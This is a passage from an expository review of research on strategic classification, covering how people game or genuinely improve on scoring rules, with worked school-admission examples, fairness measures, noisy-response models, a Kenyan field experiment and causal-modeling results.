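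*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* proves that this can happen even when the designer chooses the bar and the subsidy to serve her own interests. In the main example, scores run from 0 to 1, and the true threshold for being qualified is 0.4 in the advantaged group and 0.3 in the disadvantaged group. Without a subsidy, the designer sets the bar at about 0.40 and classifies every disadvantaged person correctly. When she can offer a subsidy, she pays 44 per cent of the disadvantaged group's costs of raising their scores and moves the bar up to about 0.55. She then wrongly rejects disadvantaged people whose original scores are between 0.3 and 0.348, about 7 per cent of the qualified people in their group. Those who are still accepted pay more than before if they have to raise their scores to reach the bar.

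The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common or serious they are. In another of the paper's examples, the designer cares twice as much about wrong rejections as about wrong acceptances, and the subsidy still helps only the designer. The harm is tiny, though, because the subsidy covers only 0.6 per cent of costs and moves the bar from 0.55 to 0.552. The result is weaker for subsidies that pay everyone up to a flat amount, because some individuals gain even though both groups can lose on average.

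In the school example, the subsidy's effect depends on the original bar. If the school had already been publishing a bar of 7, paying half of poorer applicants' costs would have admitted the fifth of qualified poorer applicants whom it used to reject, and harmed nobody. In the other case, the subsidy does harm because it gives the school a reason to set a stricter bar. The paper therefore suggests that a conscientious designer who offers a subsidy should keep classifying people as she did before.

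Everyone may also prefer that nobody could manipulate their scores. With a bar of 7 and no subsidies, average payoffs are −0.2 for richer applicants and −0.3 for poorer ones, and the school is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If applicants could not change their scores, a bar of 5 would produce no mistakes and both average payoffs would be 0. The paper gives a similar example in which both groups and the designer prefer features that nobody can manipulate, even when the alternative includes subsidies.

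### The institution's reply

An institution can answer that wrong acceptances also do harm, which social burden doesn't measure. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, and the borrower may suffer too. If places are limited, an unqualified applicant who gets in takes a place from someone else.

We can compare the two harms in the original school example, where everyone pays 1 per point. Suppose a wrong admission does harm worth w, measured in the same units as applicants' costs. Raising the bar from t by a small amount d keeps out a share d/10 of all applicants, who are unqualified, and so prevents harm of w · d/10. It also adds d to the costs of the qualified applicants below the bar, who are a share (t − 5)/10 of all applicants. The two effects balance when

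t = 5 + w.

The best bar is 6 if a wrong admission does harm worth 1, and 7 if it does harm worth 2 or more, because a bar above 7 would only reject qualified people. The strict rule is therefore justified here if a wrong admission does at least as much harm as acceptance is worth to an applicant. That may well be true of a large loan that the borrower will not repay, but it is less often true of a place on a course.

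Another reply is that the effort may be worthwhile in itself. Milli and colleagues assume that people only game their features, but they accept that a burden on qualified people may be reasonable if the rule also leads unqualified people to improve. But *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* warns that unequal access would remain a problem, because if richer applicants find it easier to improve, the resulting differences between the groups will look like fair differences in merit.

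### Similar people, different treatment

Two people with nearly identical features can also fare very differently under the same rule. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* applies the principle that a rule should treat similar people similarly. It requires that any two people's expected outcomes, or their costs, differ by at most a constant times the distance between their features.

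No fixed bar can meet this requirement. At a bar of 7, an applicant with a score of 5.01 incurs a cost of 1.99 and gets in, while one with a 4.99 incurs no cost and does not get in. As the two scores approach 5 from either side, the difference in outcome stays the same and the difference in cost stays close to 2, so no constant is large enough.

The paper's solution is to draw the bar at random and limit the probability that it falls in any small range. It assumes that people learn which bar was drawn before they respond. Suppose the school draws its bar uniformly from 6 to 8. An applicant with a 4.99 now has a 49.5 per cent chance of getting in, and one with a 5.01 has a 50.5 per cent chance. Their expected costs are 0.745 and 0.755.

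But compared with a fixed bar of 7, the random bar lowers the school's accuracy from 100 to 95 per cent. It also raises the average social burden from 0.4 to 0.43, because the burden grows faster at higher bars. The earlier sloping rule, under which the chance of admission rises from 0 at a score of 4 to 100 per cent at 6, gives every applicant the same chance as this random bar, and no one has to raise their score.

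The fixed bar is also less unfair than it looks. The applicant with a 5.01 gets in, but the cost of reaching the bar cancels almost all the value of acceptance, so her payoff is −0.99, compared with −1 for the applicant with a 4.99. An applicant might still object if acceptance has benefits that the model leaves out, or if she could easily have reached the bar but misjudged what that required.

To find the most accurate distribution of bars, the paper divides the possible bars into small ranges and solves a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem. In two experiments with simulated responses, it measures accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here weights both classes equally. It measures unfairness by dividing the difference between two people's expected outcomes by the distance between their features, and taking the largest value for any pair.

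| Data | Rule | F1 score | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Best fixed bar | 0.986 | 4.42 |
| Credit scores | Random bar, tightest limit | 0.975 | 0.10 |
| Law school records | Best fixed bar | 0.680 | 3.16 |
| Law school records | Random bar, loosest limit | 0.587 | 0.56 |
| Law school records | Random bar, tightest limit | 0.545 | 0.18 |

The credit data consist of 5,000 simulated borrowers drawn from published score distributions, and the law school data are 18,692 student records used to predict who will pass the bar exam. Enforcing fairness reduces performance only slightly on the credit data but much more on the law school data, where even the loosest fairness limit lowers the F1 score by about 0.09.

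Treating similar individuals alike did not reliably narrow the differences between groups. Among law students who passed the exam, the two racial groups' acceptance rates differed by 35 percentage points under the fixed bar. The difference rose to 43 points under the loosest limit on the random bar and fell to 31 under the tightest. The paper shows that a designer can add a separate limit on group differences, but its method then draws each group's bar from a different distribution, which the law may not allow.

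## When people do not respond as the model assumes

A bar of 7 gives the school perfect accuracy only if every applicant who could gain by raising her score does so. Suppose that at each score only a share p of applicants game, while the others present their true scores whatever the bar. With a bar of t between 5 and 7, the school wrongly admits gamers with true scores between t − 2 and 5, and wrongly rejects non-gamers between 5 and t. Its error is

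[p(7 − t) + (1 − p)(t − 5)]/10.

| Share who game | Error at a bar of 5 | Error at a bar of 6 | Error at a bar of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

If fewer than half of applicants game, the best bar is 5, because raising it would shut out more qualified non-gamers than unqualified gamers. If more than half game, the best bar is 7. Just above one half, the school gains almost nothing from the higher bar. When 51 per cent of applicants game, a bar of 7 has an error of 9.8 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for a bar of 5. But moving the bar from 5 to 7 raises the social burden on qualified applicants from 0 to 0.4.

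The two bars also misclassify different people. The only mistakes at a bar of 5 are admitting unqualified applicants who game, while the only mistakes at a bar of 7 are rejecting qualified applicants because they presented their true scores. If 80 per cent of applicants game, a bar of 7 misclassifies only 4 per cent of all applicants, but 8 per cent of the qualified ones. A school that doesn't know how many people game could choose 6, which has an error of 10 per cent whatever p is, whereas the error at 5 or 7 could be as high as 20 per cent.

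The jump disappears when labels are less certain. Suppose again that an applicant's chance of being qualified is a tenth of her score. Raising the bar slightly from t then excludes gamers with a true score of t − 2 and non-gamers with a true score of t, so their average true score is t − 2p. The school should raise the bar until this average reaches 5, at which point half of the people excluded are qualified. The best bar is therefore 5 + 2p, which rises steadily from 5 to 7 as more people game.

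The school can also be wrong about the cost. Suppose everyone games, and the school believes that a point costs 1.

| True cost per point | Farthest anyone will climb | Error at a bar of 5 | Error at a bar of 7 | Best bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 points | 40% | 20% | 9 |
| 1 | 2 points | 20% | 0% | 7 |
| 2 | 1 point | 10% | 10% | 6 |

If a point really costs 2, planning for gaming gains the school nothing, because the bar of 5 admits unqualified applicants between 4 and 5, and the bar of 7 rejects just as many qualified applicants between 5 and 6. If a point costs 0.5, the bar of 7 is much better than the bar of 5 but still admits everyone above 3. Overestimating the cost by a factor of two does more damage than underestimating it by the same factor, because applicants then climb two points further than the school expects, rather than one point less.

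### Spikes and gaps that real data lack

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that perfect best responses are a poor basis for studying strategic classification. In economics, microfoundations are assumptions about individuals that explain how a whole population behaves.

Perfect responses would be obvious in the data. With a bar of 7, a fifth of all applicants would present exactly 7, and nobody would present a score between 5 and 7. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that when costs are continuous and rise with distance, perfect responses make the distribution of features discontinuous if they change it at all.

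Two common refinements of the model do not solve the problem. If costs differ between people, that changes who raises their score to the threshold, but not where they stop. If people respond only approximately optimally, some overshoot the threshold, and the spike in scores there spreads out. But nobody stops partway, so the gap below the threshold remains.

Jagadeesan and colleagues look for these marks in three sets of data:

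- American credit scores from 2003 ran from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan. The distribution of scores appears continuous, with no jump at 620.
- Yelp, a review site, rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews that push a rating over a rounding point. An earlier study had found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at these points.
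- New York's high school exit exams did have jumps at the passing scores, because teachers adjusted pupils' marks to put them just above. After the state reformed its grading in 2012, the jumps disappeared.

The credit data are weaker evidence than they look. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cutoffs and consider other features, and either practice would make a spike less distinct. We also can't tell from a missing spike how much gaming there is, because many people may try to reach a cutoff and miss it. The exams are more informative. Teachers, who knew the passing score and could set a pupil's mark exactly, behaved much as the model predicts. Pupils were aiming for the same score but could not choose their exact marks.

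### Retraining when a few people never respond

The theory of retraining can also fail when a small number of people do not respond. In the earlier example, a school could set its bar only at whole and half points. It moved the bar from 5 to 5.5 and then to 6, which was a stable rule. Now suppose that one applicant in ten always presents her true score.

| Published bar | Error after people respond | Best bar on the presented scores | Error the school expects from that bar |
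|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 5.5 | 5% |
| 5.5 | 14% | 6 | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 5 | 9% |

At a bar of 6, the only people who present a score between 5 and 6 are qualified applicants who do not game. If the school lowers the bar to 5 to admit them, gamers with scores between 3 and 5 raise their scores to 5, and the cycle starts again.

Jagadeesan and colleagues study rules based on a single score, where the probability of being qualified rises with the score. They prove that a stable rule exists if everyone responds perfectly or if nobody responds, but that none exists if even a tiny share of randomly chosen people never respond while everyone else responds perfectly. Repeated retraining then moves the bar back and forth between the best bar for people who never game and some higher one. In a simulation with 100,000 people, the bar swung widely once a very small share stopped responding.

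This result is a much smaller problem for a designer who commits to a rule than for one who retrains. If the school had published a bar of 7 and kept it, the same tenth of applicants would have raised its error from 0 to only 2 per cent.

### Why perfect responses lead to strict rules

The third objection is that a designer who assumes perfect responses will set the bar too high. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the standard model with every other model of behaviour that meets two conditions: nobody spends more on changing her features than acceptance is worth to her, and lowering the bar never causes the rejection of anyone who would have been accepted at the higher one. These conditions allow for people who never game the classifier, game it only sometimes or misjudge the bar.

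For a single score, and under some other mild assumptions, the optimal bar in these models is never higher than in the standard model. Someone below the bar can get in only if reaching it costs less than acceptance is worth. The standard model assumes that everyone for whom the climb is worthwhile makes it, so the designer has to keep out the largest possible group of unqualified climbers. In the formula 5 + 2p, for example, the best bar reaches 7 only when everybody games. A higher bar is never easier to reach, so the standard model's bar also has the highest social burden.

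Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore argue, on moral grounds, that a designer choosing among several plausible models of behaviour should not pick the one that imposes the greatest burden on the people she judges.

However, this comparison assumes that the cost function is correct. If the school believes that a point costs 1 when it actually costs 0.5, its bar of 7 is too lenient, because the best bar is 9. A rule that assumes perfect responses is therefore strict only relative to the designer's estimate of the costs, which may be too high.

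### Noisy response

As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response. Each person sees a slightly wrong version of the rule and makes a best response to that version. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so people are right on average. The model does not specify where the errors come from. People may, for example, misunderstand the rule or lack precise control over their features.

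Suppose half of the school's applicants think the bar is 0.5 higher than it is, and the other half think it is 0.5 lower. If the bar is 7, applicants in the first half aim for 7.5, and qualified ones between 5 and 5.5 give up because that seems too far. Applicants in the second half aim for 6.5 and fail, so the school rejects all the qualified ones among them below 7. The total error is 12.5 per cent. It falls to 7.5 per cent at a bar of 6, and is the same for every bar from 5 to 6.5. As with the secret bar, people who underestimate what the school requires make the most damaging mistakes.

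Noisy response removes the spike and the gap because people aim at many different points around the bar. Presented scores also change gradually when the designer moves the bar. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this smoothness guarantees at least one locally stable rule, even when some people never respond. Small adjustments to such a rule would not improve its performance on the designer's current data. In simulations, the noise greatly reduced the swings in retraining.

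Noise can also reduce the social burden of the optimal threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this burden is strictly lower under noisy responses than under perfect ones when there is a single score and the cost of changing it equals the distance moved. In their simulations, the optimal threshold fell as the noise level σ increased. They add noise to the rule people see rather than to the features people present, because random changes to the features could cost people more than acceptance is worth.

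To use this model, a designer has to know σ as well as the costs. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that she survey people about how they perceive the rule. If her estimate is σ̃ and there are m features, the resulting loss of accuracy is at most

√(m · |σ² − σ̃²| / min(σ², σ̃²)).

This guarantee is loose. Even with an error of 1 per cent in σ², it allows a loss of 10 percentage points with one feature and almost 39 points with 15 features.

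### A field experiment in Kenya

The most direct evidence on how people respond comes from an experiment in Nairobi. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report the results in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, an updated version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They enrolled 1,557 adults, who installed a smartphone app similar to those that Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards that depended on how people used their phones.

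The experiment first measured the cost of changing each behaviour. In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones, so the data showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid some of them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed, as Frankel and Kartik do, that changing a behaviour by Δ costs cΔ²/2. A person who earns β per action then changes her behaviour by β/c, so a larger response to the same payment indicates a lower cost.

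The estimates of c were 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. A typical participant who earned 1 cent per action would therefore send about 29 more texts a week, but make only about two more calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about 10 dollars, if the app guessed that they belonged to a certain group, such as people with high incomes. The app guessed with one of two linear rules, which researchers assigned at random. They trained the standard rule on normal behaviour and the robust rule on the behaviour they expected once people responded, given the estimated costs. They also chose at random which participants would see the formula. Those participants could use a calculator in the app to find out how much any change in behaviour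 would earn them.

When participants did not see the rule's formula, they often guessed wrong, and only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded. When they did see it, about three quarters were. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant. For instance, the standard rule for high incomes paid for calls made and deducted money for texts sent. Participants who saw this rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts than in control weeks, but the standard errors were 13 and 11, so neither change is clearly different from zero.

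Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing what the app paid each person with what a perfect guess would have paid. The table shows the typical error in dollars (the square root of the average squared error) across all the groups the app tried to identify.

| Rule | Predicted, no gaming | Predicted, formula disclosed | Actual, formula hidden | Actual, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
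| Standard | 3.66 | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.74 | 4.02 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. With both formulas disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard rule's, but 9 per cent higher than the standard rule's had been with its formula hidden. Anticipating gaming therefore helped even though real people did not respond perfectly.

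However, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was only 0.51 dollars, compared with the 3.76 the model predicted. The robust rule performed roughly as expected, but the standard rule did far better than predicted. With costs of this form, gaming does harm mainly when people differ in how much they do it. Participants probably gamed less, or more uniformly, than the cost estimates implied.

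In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that people's responses were roughly proportional to the size of the payment, as the model's assumed costs imply. Participants seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, but the data on penalties were sparse.

The appendix also gives reasons to be cautious about the size of the robust rule's advantage. The researchers chose what the app would guess partly by looking for cases where the two rules differed enough, which tends to favour cases sensitive to gaming. After the experiment, they also found mistakes in their cost estimates, but these mattered little because the typical robust rule they had used still achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement expected from a corrected one.

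The experiment also differs from classification because the payment rose or fell with every call or text, so there was no threshold to reach except the upper and lower limits on payments. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the experiment as evidence that people overshoot and undershoot a decision boundary, but a linear payment has no such boundary. The experiment does show that people's responses vary a great deal even when the formula is on their screens, but it cannot show whether an applicant who knows that she needs a 7 would present exactly 7.

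### Committing to one rule without knowing the costs

Measuring costs in Kenya took months of weekly payments. A cheaper method would be to ask people what they think others would do. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how far Kenyan phone users would change their behaviour for a given payment. Respondents hardly distinguished between easy and hard changes. For seven behaviours used to predict income and intelligence, the highest measured cost was about 100 times the lowest, but the guesses implied a ratio of only about 1.5.

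Even these poor guesses helped somewhat with high incomes. According to the model, a rule based on them would have an error of 3.64 dollars under disclosure, compared with 3.88 for the standard rule and 3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. The guesses gave no improvement for intelligence. Nobody tested the survey-based rules on participants.

The 2020 version of the paper includes a similar test in a simulation. With the correct costs, the robust rule had an average squared error of 1.9. The error rose to 10.8 when Björkegren and colleagues doubled the assumed costs and ignored how changing one behaviour can affect the cost of changing another. Ordinary regression, which ignores gaming, had an error of 3,961. The researchers designed this case to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the gap is not typical, but it shows that a rough estimate of costs can be much better than none.

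No general guarantee of this kind is possible. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that even the smallest error in the costs can be disastrous for some populations. Suppose that half of the school's applicants are qualified and have a score of 5.01, while the other half are unqualified and have a score of 4.99. If a point costs 1, a bar of 7 separates them perfectly, because reaching it costs the qualified applicants 1.99, which is less than admission is worth to them, and would cost the unqualified ones 2.01, which is more. But if a point really costs 1.02, reaching 7 would cost even the qualified applicants about 2.03, so nobody tries and the school rejects everyone. An error of 2 per cent in the cost reduces the school's accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, although a bar of 6.96 would have made no mistakes.

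The theorem covers linear rules with several features and costs based on a distance that can weight each feature differently. For any two such costs with different weights, there is a population for which each cost has a rule that makes no errors, but every rule that is perfect under one cost is no better than a coin toss under the other. A designer who finds a perfect rule for her assumed cost may therefore have learned nothing about how it will perform under the true cost.

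The theorem requires a population chosen to make the error as damaging as possible. In the school example, almost everyone must be close to the point where climbing stops being worthwhile. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the same 2 per cent error would lower the school's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also studied populations in which the features of each class follow a normal distribution, and found that using the wrong cost can still do considerable harm.

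Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider decisions that can be made only once, such as how to allocate vaccines in an epidemic, or where even one bad round would be harmful. Methods that learn over many rounds keep the average loss low, but they do not guarantee a low loss in any single round.

One solution is to choose the rule that does best under the worst plausible cost. Suppose the school knows only that a point costs between 0.5 and 2. The best bar would be 9 at the lowest cost and 6 at the highest. A bar of 7.5 has an error of 15 per cent at both extremes and less in between, whereas a bar of 7 could have an error of 20 per cent. The drawback is that if a point does cost 1, the bar of 7.5 has an error of 5 per cent, while a bar of 7 would have none.

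For rules with several features, the method uses a loss that allows for the most that gaming could add to anyone's score. A linear rule with weights β accepts a person with features x if β · x is at least 0, leaving out the constant term. Let u be the farthest distance anyone will move, and let ‖β‖* be the most that one unit of distance can add to the score. This second number is large when the rule gives a lot of weight to features that are cheap to change. For a person with label y, which is +1 or −1, the loss is

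max(0, 1 − y(β · x + u‖β‖*)).

The average of this loss is at least the rule's error rate after people respond. The designer specifies a set of plausible costs, and the algorithm looks for the weights that minimize the highest average loss over the set. It also penalizes ‖β‖* to reduce the rule's reliance on features that are easy to change.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that their algorithms converge to the solution of this worst-case problem, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T steps. For the most common measures of distance, this rate does not depend on the number of features. Levanon and Rosenfeld's training method works for more kinds of response but has no such guarantee.

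With high probability, the designer's error rate on new people is also at most the average loss on her sample plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. This limit holds for every cost in the set at once, so it remains valid if costs change over time but stay within the set. It may be far above the actual error rate, because the loss also counts people whom the rule classifies correctly by a narrow margin. The limit does not apply if the true cost is outside the set, and the method still assumes that people know the rule and make a best response to it.

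### What people can learn

One defence of the standard model is that it is simple and gives a useful limit. A designer who knows the costs can work out how everyone would respond, without estimating how many people game or how badly they misread the rule. In the school example, she also learns that no bar above 7 is worth considering, as long as the other applicants meet the two conditions of Jagadeesan and colleagues. Noisy response approaches the standard model as σ falls towards zero, so perfect responses can be seen as the endpoint of people gradually learning the rule.

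There is some evidence for such learning. In Kenya, seeing the formula roughly doubled the share of changes in the rewarded direction. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 from it in one day. In the 2020 version of their paper, they mention a study of fish sellers in Chile, which found that stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could teach sellers how inspections worked and help them evade the ban.

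These cases suggest that people can get better at gaming a rule when they have time and enough to gain, but they do not establish that a whole population will respond almost perfectly. One determined fraudster can ruin a lender even if most borrowers never think about the scoring rule. The Kenyan participants received new random challenges from week to week, so the experiment provides little evidence about a rule that stays in force for years.

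People can correct their mistakes about the rule as they learn, but they do not necessarily gain more control over their features. New York's teachers could choose the exact mark they wanted, while a pupil who knows the passing score still cannot choose to get exactly that score. If responses are noisy because people have poor control over their features, publishing the rule for longer will not remove the noise, and a designer who waits for perfect responses may keep her threshold too high indefinitely.

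## When changing features also changes the person

Studying for an entrance exam and buying books that nobody reads can both change the features a school uses for admission, but only studying makes the pupil a better student. Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against the label for a person's original features, so their model treats both changes alike. If a pupil was unqualified before she studied, admitting her counts as a mistake even if she has since learned enough to qualify.

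Suppose that applicants in the school example can raise their scores only by studying, still at a cost of 1 per point, and that anyone who reaches 5 is qualified. If the school publishes a bar of 5, applicants between 3 and 5 study until they reach it. The school then admits exactly the applicants who are qualified.

| Published bar | Accuracy if applicants game | Accuracy if applicants study | Share of applicants qualified after studying |
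|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| 6 | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The bar of 7 is no longer more accurate than a bar of 5, and its social burden is higher. It also leads applicants between 5 and 7 to study although they are already qualified, while those between 3 and 5, who could have become qualified by studying, give up.

This comparison assumes that nobody can fake a score. Usually people can do some of both, and the rule affects which they choose.

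### Rewarding useful effort

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) describe a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. An evaluator sees only the features these activities produce. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person divides her effort to get the highest score she can.

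Their main example is a class with a test and homework. Suppose that marks grow in proportion to the time a student spends:

| Activity | Test marks per hour | Homework marks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

If only the test counts, students cheat, because an hour of cheating raises the test mark by 3 and an hour of studying raises it by 2. If the test and the homework each count for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade because it raises both marks, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 1.5 because it raises only one. Students then study, although studying is not the fastest way to raise either mark. A review site can use the same idea to rank restaurants. An owner can buy good reviews or pay people to visit, but better food brings in both, so a ranking that balances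 reviews and visits gives owners more reason to improve the food.

The teacher has no such option if cheating is too productive. If cheating and copying each earn 5 marks per hour, a student can replace an hour of study with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying. This keeps both marks the same and leaves her 0.2 hours to raise them further. As long as higher marks lead to a higher grade, no grading scheme will make her study.

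Kleinberg and Raghavan define the substitutability of an activity as the least effort that can replace one hour of it without lowering any feature. It is never more than 1, because an hour of the activity can always replace itself. For studying, it is 0.8 when cheating and copying earn 5 marks per hour, and 1 when they earn 3. Some rule can lead a person to spend all her effort on an activity if and only if its substitutability is 1.

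The proof relies on the fact that every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. Here the first problem is to find the replacement for an hour of studying that takes the least time. The dual is to find the weights on the test and the homework that make an hour of studying worth as much as possible, while no activity is worth more than 1 per hour. If no replacement takes less than an hour, some weights make studying worth the full 1, and no other activity is worth more.

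The main theorem extends this to mixtures of activities. If some rule that rewards higher feature values can produce a given division of effort, a linear rule can too, and a fast algorithm finds its weights. Whether such a rule exists does not depend on the size of the person's budget or on how quickly her returns diminish, although the right weights do. Finding the best division of effort that some rule can produce is NP-hard in general, but feasible if the evaluator wants to encourage only a few activities.

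The theorem covers a single person whose options the evaluator knows, and it assumes that every extra mark helps that person. This assumption fails when there is a pass mark, because people then have no reason to do more than pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adapts the approach to accept-or-reject decisions and to people who do not fully understand the rule or how their features affect one another.

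### Choosing a rule to raise average quality

*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) considers a population whose members start with different features. The designer wants to maximize average quality after everyone has responded. Quality is a weighted sum of a person's features, and the designer may see only some of them. For example, an insurer that wants safer driving may have data on acceleration and braking but not on a driver's other habits.

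If the insurer sets premiums by a linear score, the best weights are those of the true quality formula, restricted to the features the insurer can see. The insurer needs no data on how people drive now to choose these weights. Taken literally, the model implies that people would either leave their features unchanged or change them without limit, because the reward and the cost both grow in proportion to the size of the change. The result is therefore more useful as advice about which direction of change to reward.

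A pass mark affects only the people just below it, so the designer also needs to know where people start. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the gain in average quality is

(quality gained per unit moved) × (average distance moved, over the whole population).

They give an example in which these two factors conflict. In school terms, suppose that projects and exam scores contribute equally to quality, that no applicant has done a project, and that the range of exam scores is 20 times the farthest distance anyone will move. A pass mark on the sum of the two produces the most quality per unit moved, but few applicants are close enough to it to respond. If the school instead requires a project that is just within everyone's reach, everyone does one, and average quality rises 20 times as much as it would with the pass mark.

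To set the best pass mark, the designer has to find one with many people just below it, which is hard when there are many features. An algorithm by Haghtalab and colleagues achieves roughly a quarter of the largest possible gain if the features contain some random measurement noise and the designer has a tool for finding dense regions of the data.

Their goal doesn't depend on whether the decisions are correct. If quality in the school example is just the score, any bar from 2 to 10 leads a fifth of applicants to study and raises the average score by 0.2. By that goal, a bar of 2 is as good as a bar of 5, although it would admit everyone, including the half who are still unqualified. The "welfare" in the paper's title also leaves out the burden that the effort places on people.

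### Why a designer needs causal knowledge

Both of these models assume that the designer knows which changes make people better, but this can be hard to judge. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, although it sounds as if it would. They argue that any method that reliably produces improvement must solve a problem of cause and effect.

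Suppose a software company notices that applicants who contribute to open-source projects are better engineers. There are two possible explanations:

- contributions → skill
- skill → contributions

A company that rewards contributions will get better engineers if people learn by contributing. But if contributions only reflect the skill people already have, unskilled applicants who add contributions will be no better than before. Both explanations can fit the company's records equally well.

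Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

I(f) = E[true label after people respond to f] − E[true label before].

They say a rule incentivizes improvement if this number is positive and gaming if it is not. It can be negative. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child-welfare tool that counted a family's past use of public services as a sign of risk. Families might avoid food stamps or public housing to keep their scores low, which could leave their children worse off.

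A natural precaution is to use only features that cause the label. However, Miller and colleagues show that a rule can bring about improvement without using any. Consider this causal graph:

study → mastery → test score

The school cares about mastery, but its rule rewards only the test score. Forging a higher score would not increase mastery. Suppose a pupil can increase her study by a and her score by b at a cost of ½(a² − 2ab + 2b²), and each extra point of score is worth 1 to her. Raising her score by 1 costs 1 without extra study, but only 0.5 if she also studies 1 unit more. Her best response is to raise both by 1, which increases her mastery by 1. If the cost were ½(a² + b²), she would raise her score by 1 without studying more. The same rule on the same graph can therefore lead to improvement or gaming, depending on the costs.

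Their main theorem shows how a method for designing such rules could be used to discover causes. Imagine a method that takes any data distribution and any cost function, and either finds a rule that brings about improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose we also know which variables have a direct causal link, but not which way each link runs. To find the direction of the link between A and B:

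1. Treat B as the label to improve.
2. Make changes to A free and every other change too expensive.
3. Run the method. If it finds a rule, changing A can improve B, so A causes B. If it reports failure, B causes A.

Running the imagined method once per link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph. In general, observational data cannot reveal all these directions, although experiments can. The method must therefore have causal knowledge from some other source.

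The proof assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A raises the average of B. This assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail if A affects how much B varies but not B's average.

Miller and colleagues stress that these are not "hardness results per se". A designer can run experiments, use what others have learned, or publish several rules and compare the outcomes, as in performative prediction. She may also pick a good rule by luck. The reduction requires a method that works for every cost function, including the artificial ones in step 2. A school can therefore find one rule that makes its pupils study without knowing the whole causal graph.

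They prove a similar result about the outcome-monotonic costs that Milli and colleagues used. In their causal version, a change has zero cost exactly when it does not raise the person's expected label. Anyone who knows these costs can identify which features cause the label by checking which changes have a positive cost, so a designer cannot work out the costs without causal knowledge. This argument depends on the causal version. Milli and colleagues instead used the likelihood that people with given features are qualified, which a designer can estimate from ordinary data if she assumes that people only game the classifier.

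### When people can both game and improve

Suppose that a quarter of the applicants who raise their scores fake them and the rest study. With a bar of 5, the school admits 65 qualified and 5 unqualified students out of every 100 applicants. With a bar of 7, it admits 50, all qualified. The higher bar is more accurate, but lowering it to 5 adds three qualified students for each unqualified one.

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces accuracy with the goal of admitting as many qualified people as possible while admitting few or no unqualified ones. In its first model, the designer chooses which criteria to accept from a list. Each person meets the accepted criterion that is easiest for her, as long as acceptance is worth more to her than the effort. Meeting it may or may not make her qualified.

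A bank's customers might make themselves look more creditworthy by moving their spending between credit cards or by taking a course in managing money. Only the course makes them better borrowers. If the bank accepts either as evidence of creditworthiness, customers who find it easier to move their spending will do that. If it accepts only the course, some of those customers will take the course instead.

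A bank that wants no bad loans can quickly find the best list of criteria. It starts by accepting every criterion. If the easiest criterion for someone to meet would leave her unqualified, the bank removes it and checks again. The removal is always necessary, because that criterion would still be her easiest on any shorter list that included it. The procedure ends with the longest list that produces no bad loans, which also produces the most good ones. But Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the bank accepts a certain number of bad loans in exchange for more good ones, finding the best list is NP-hard.

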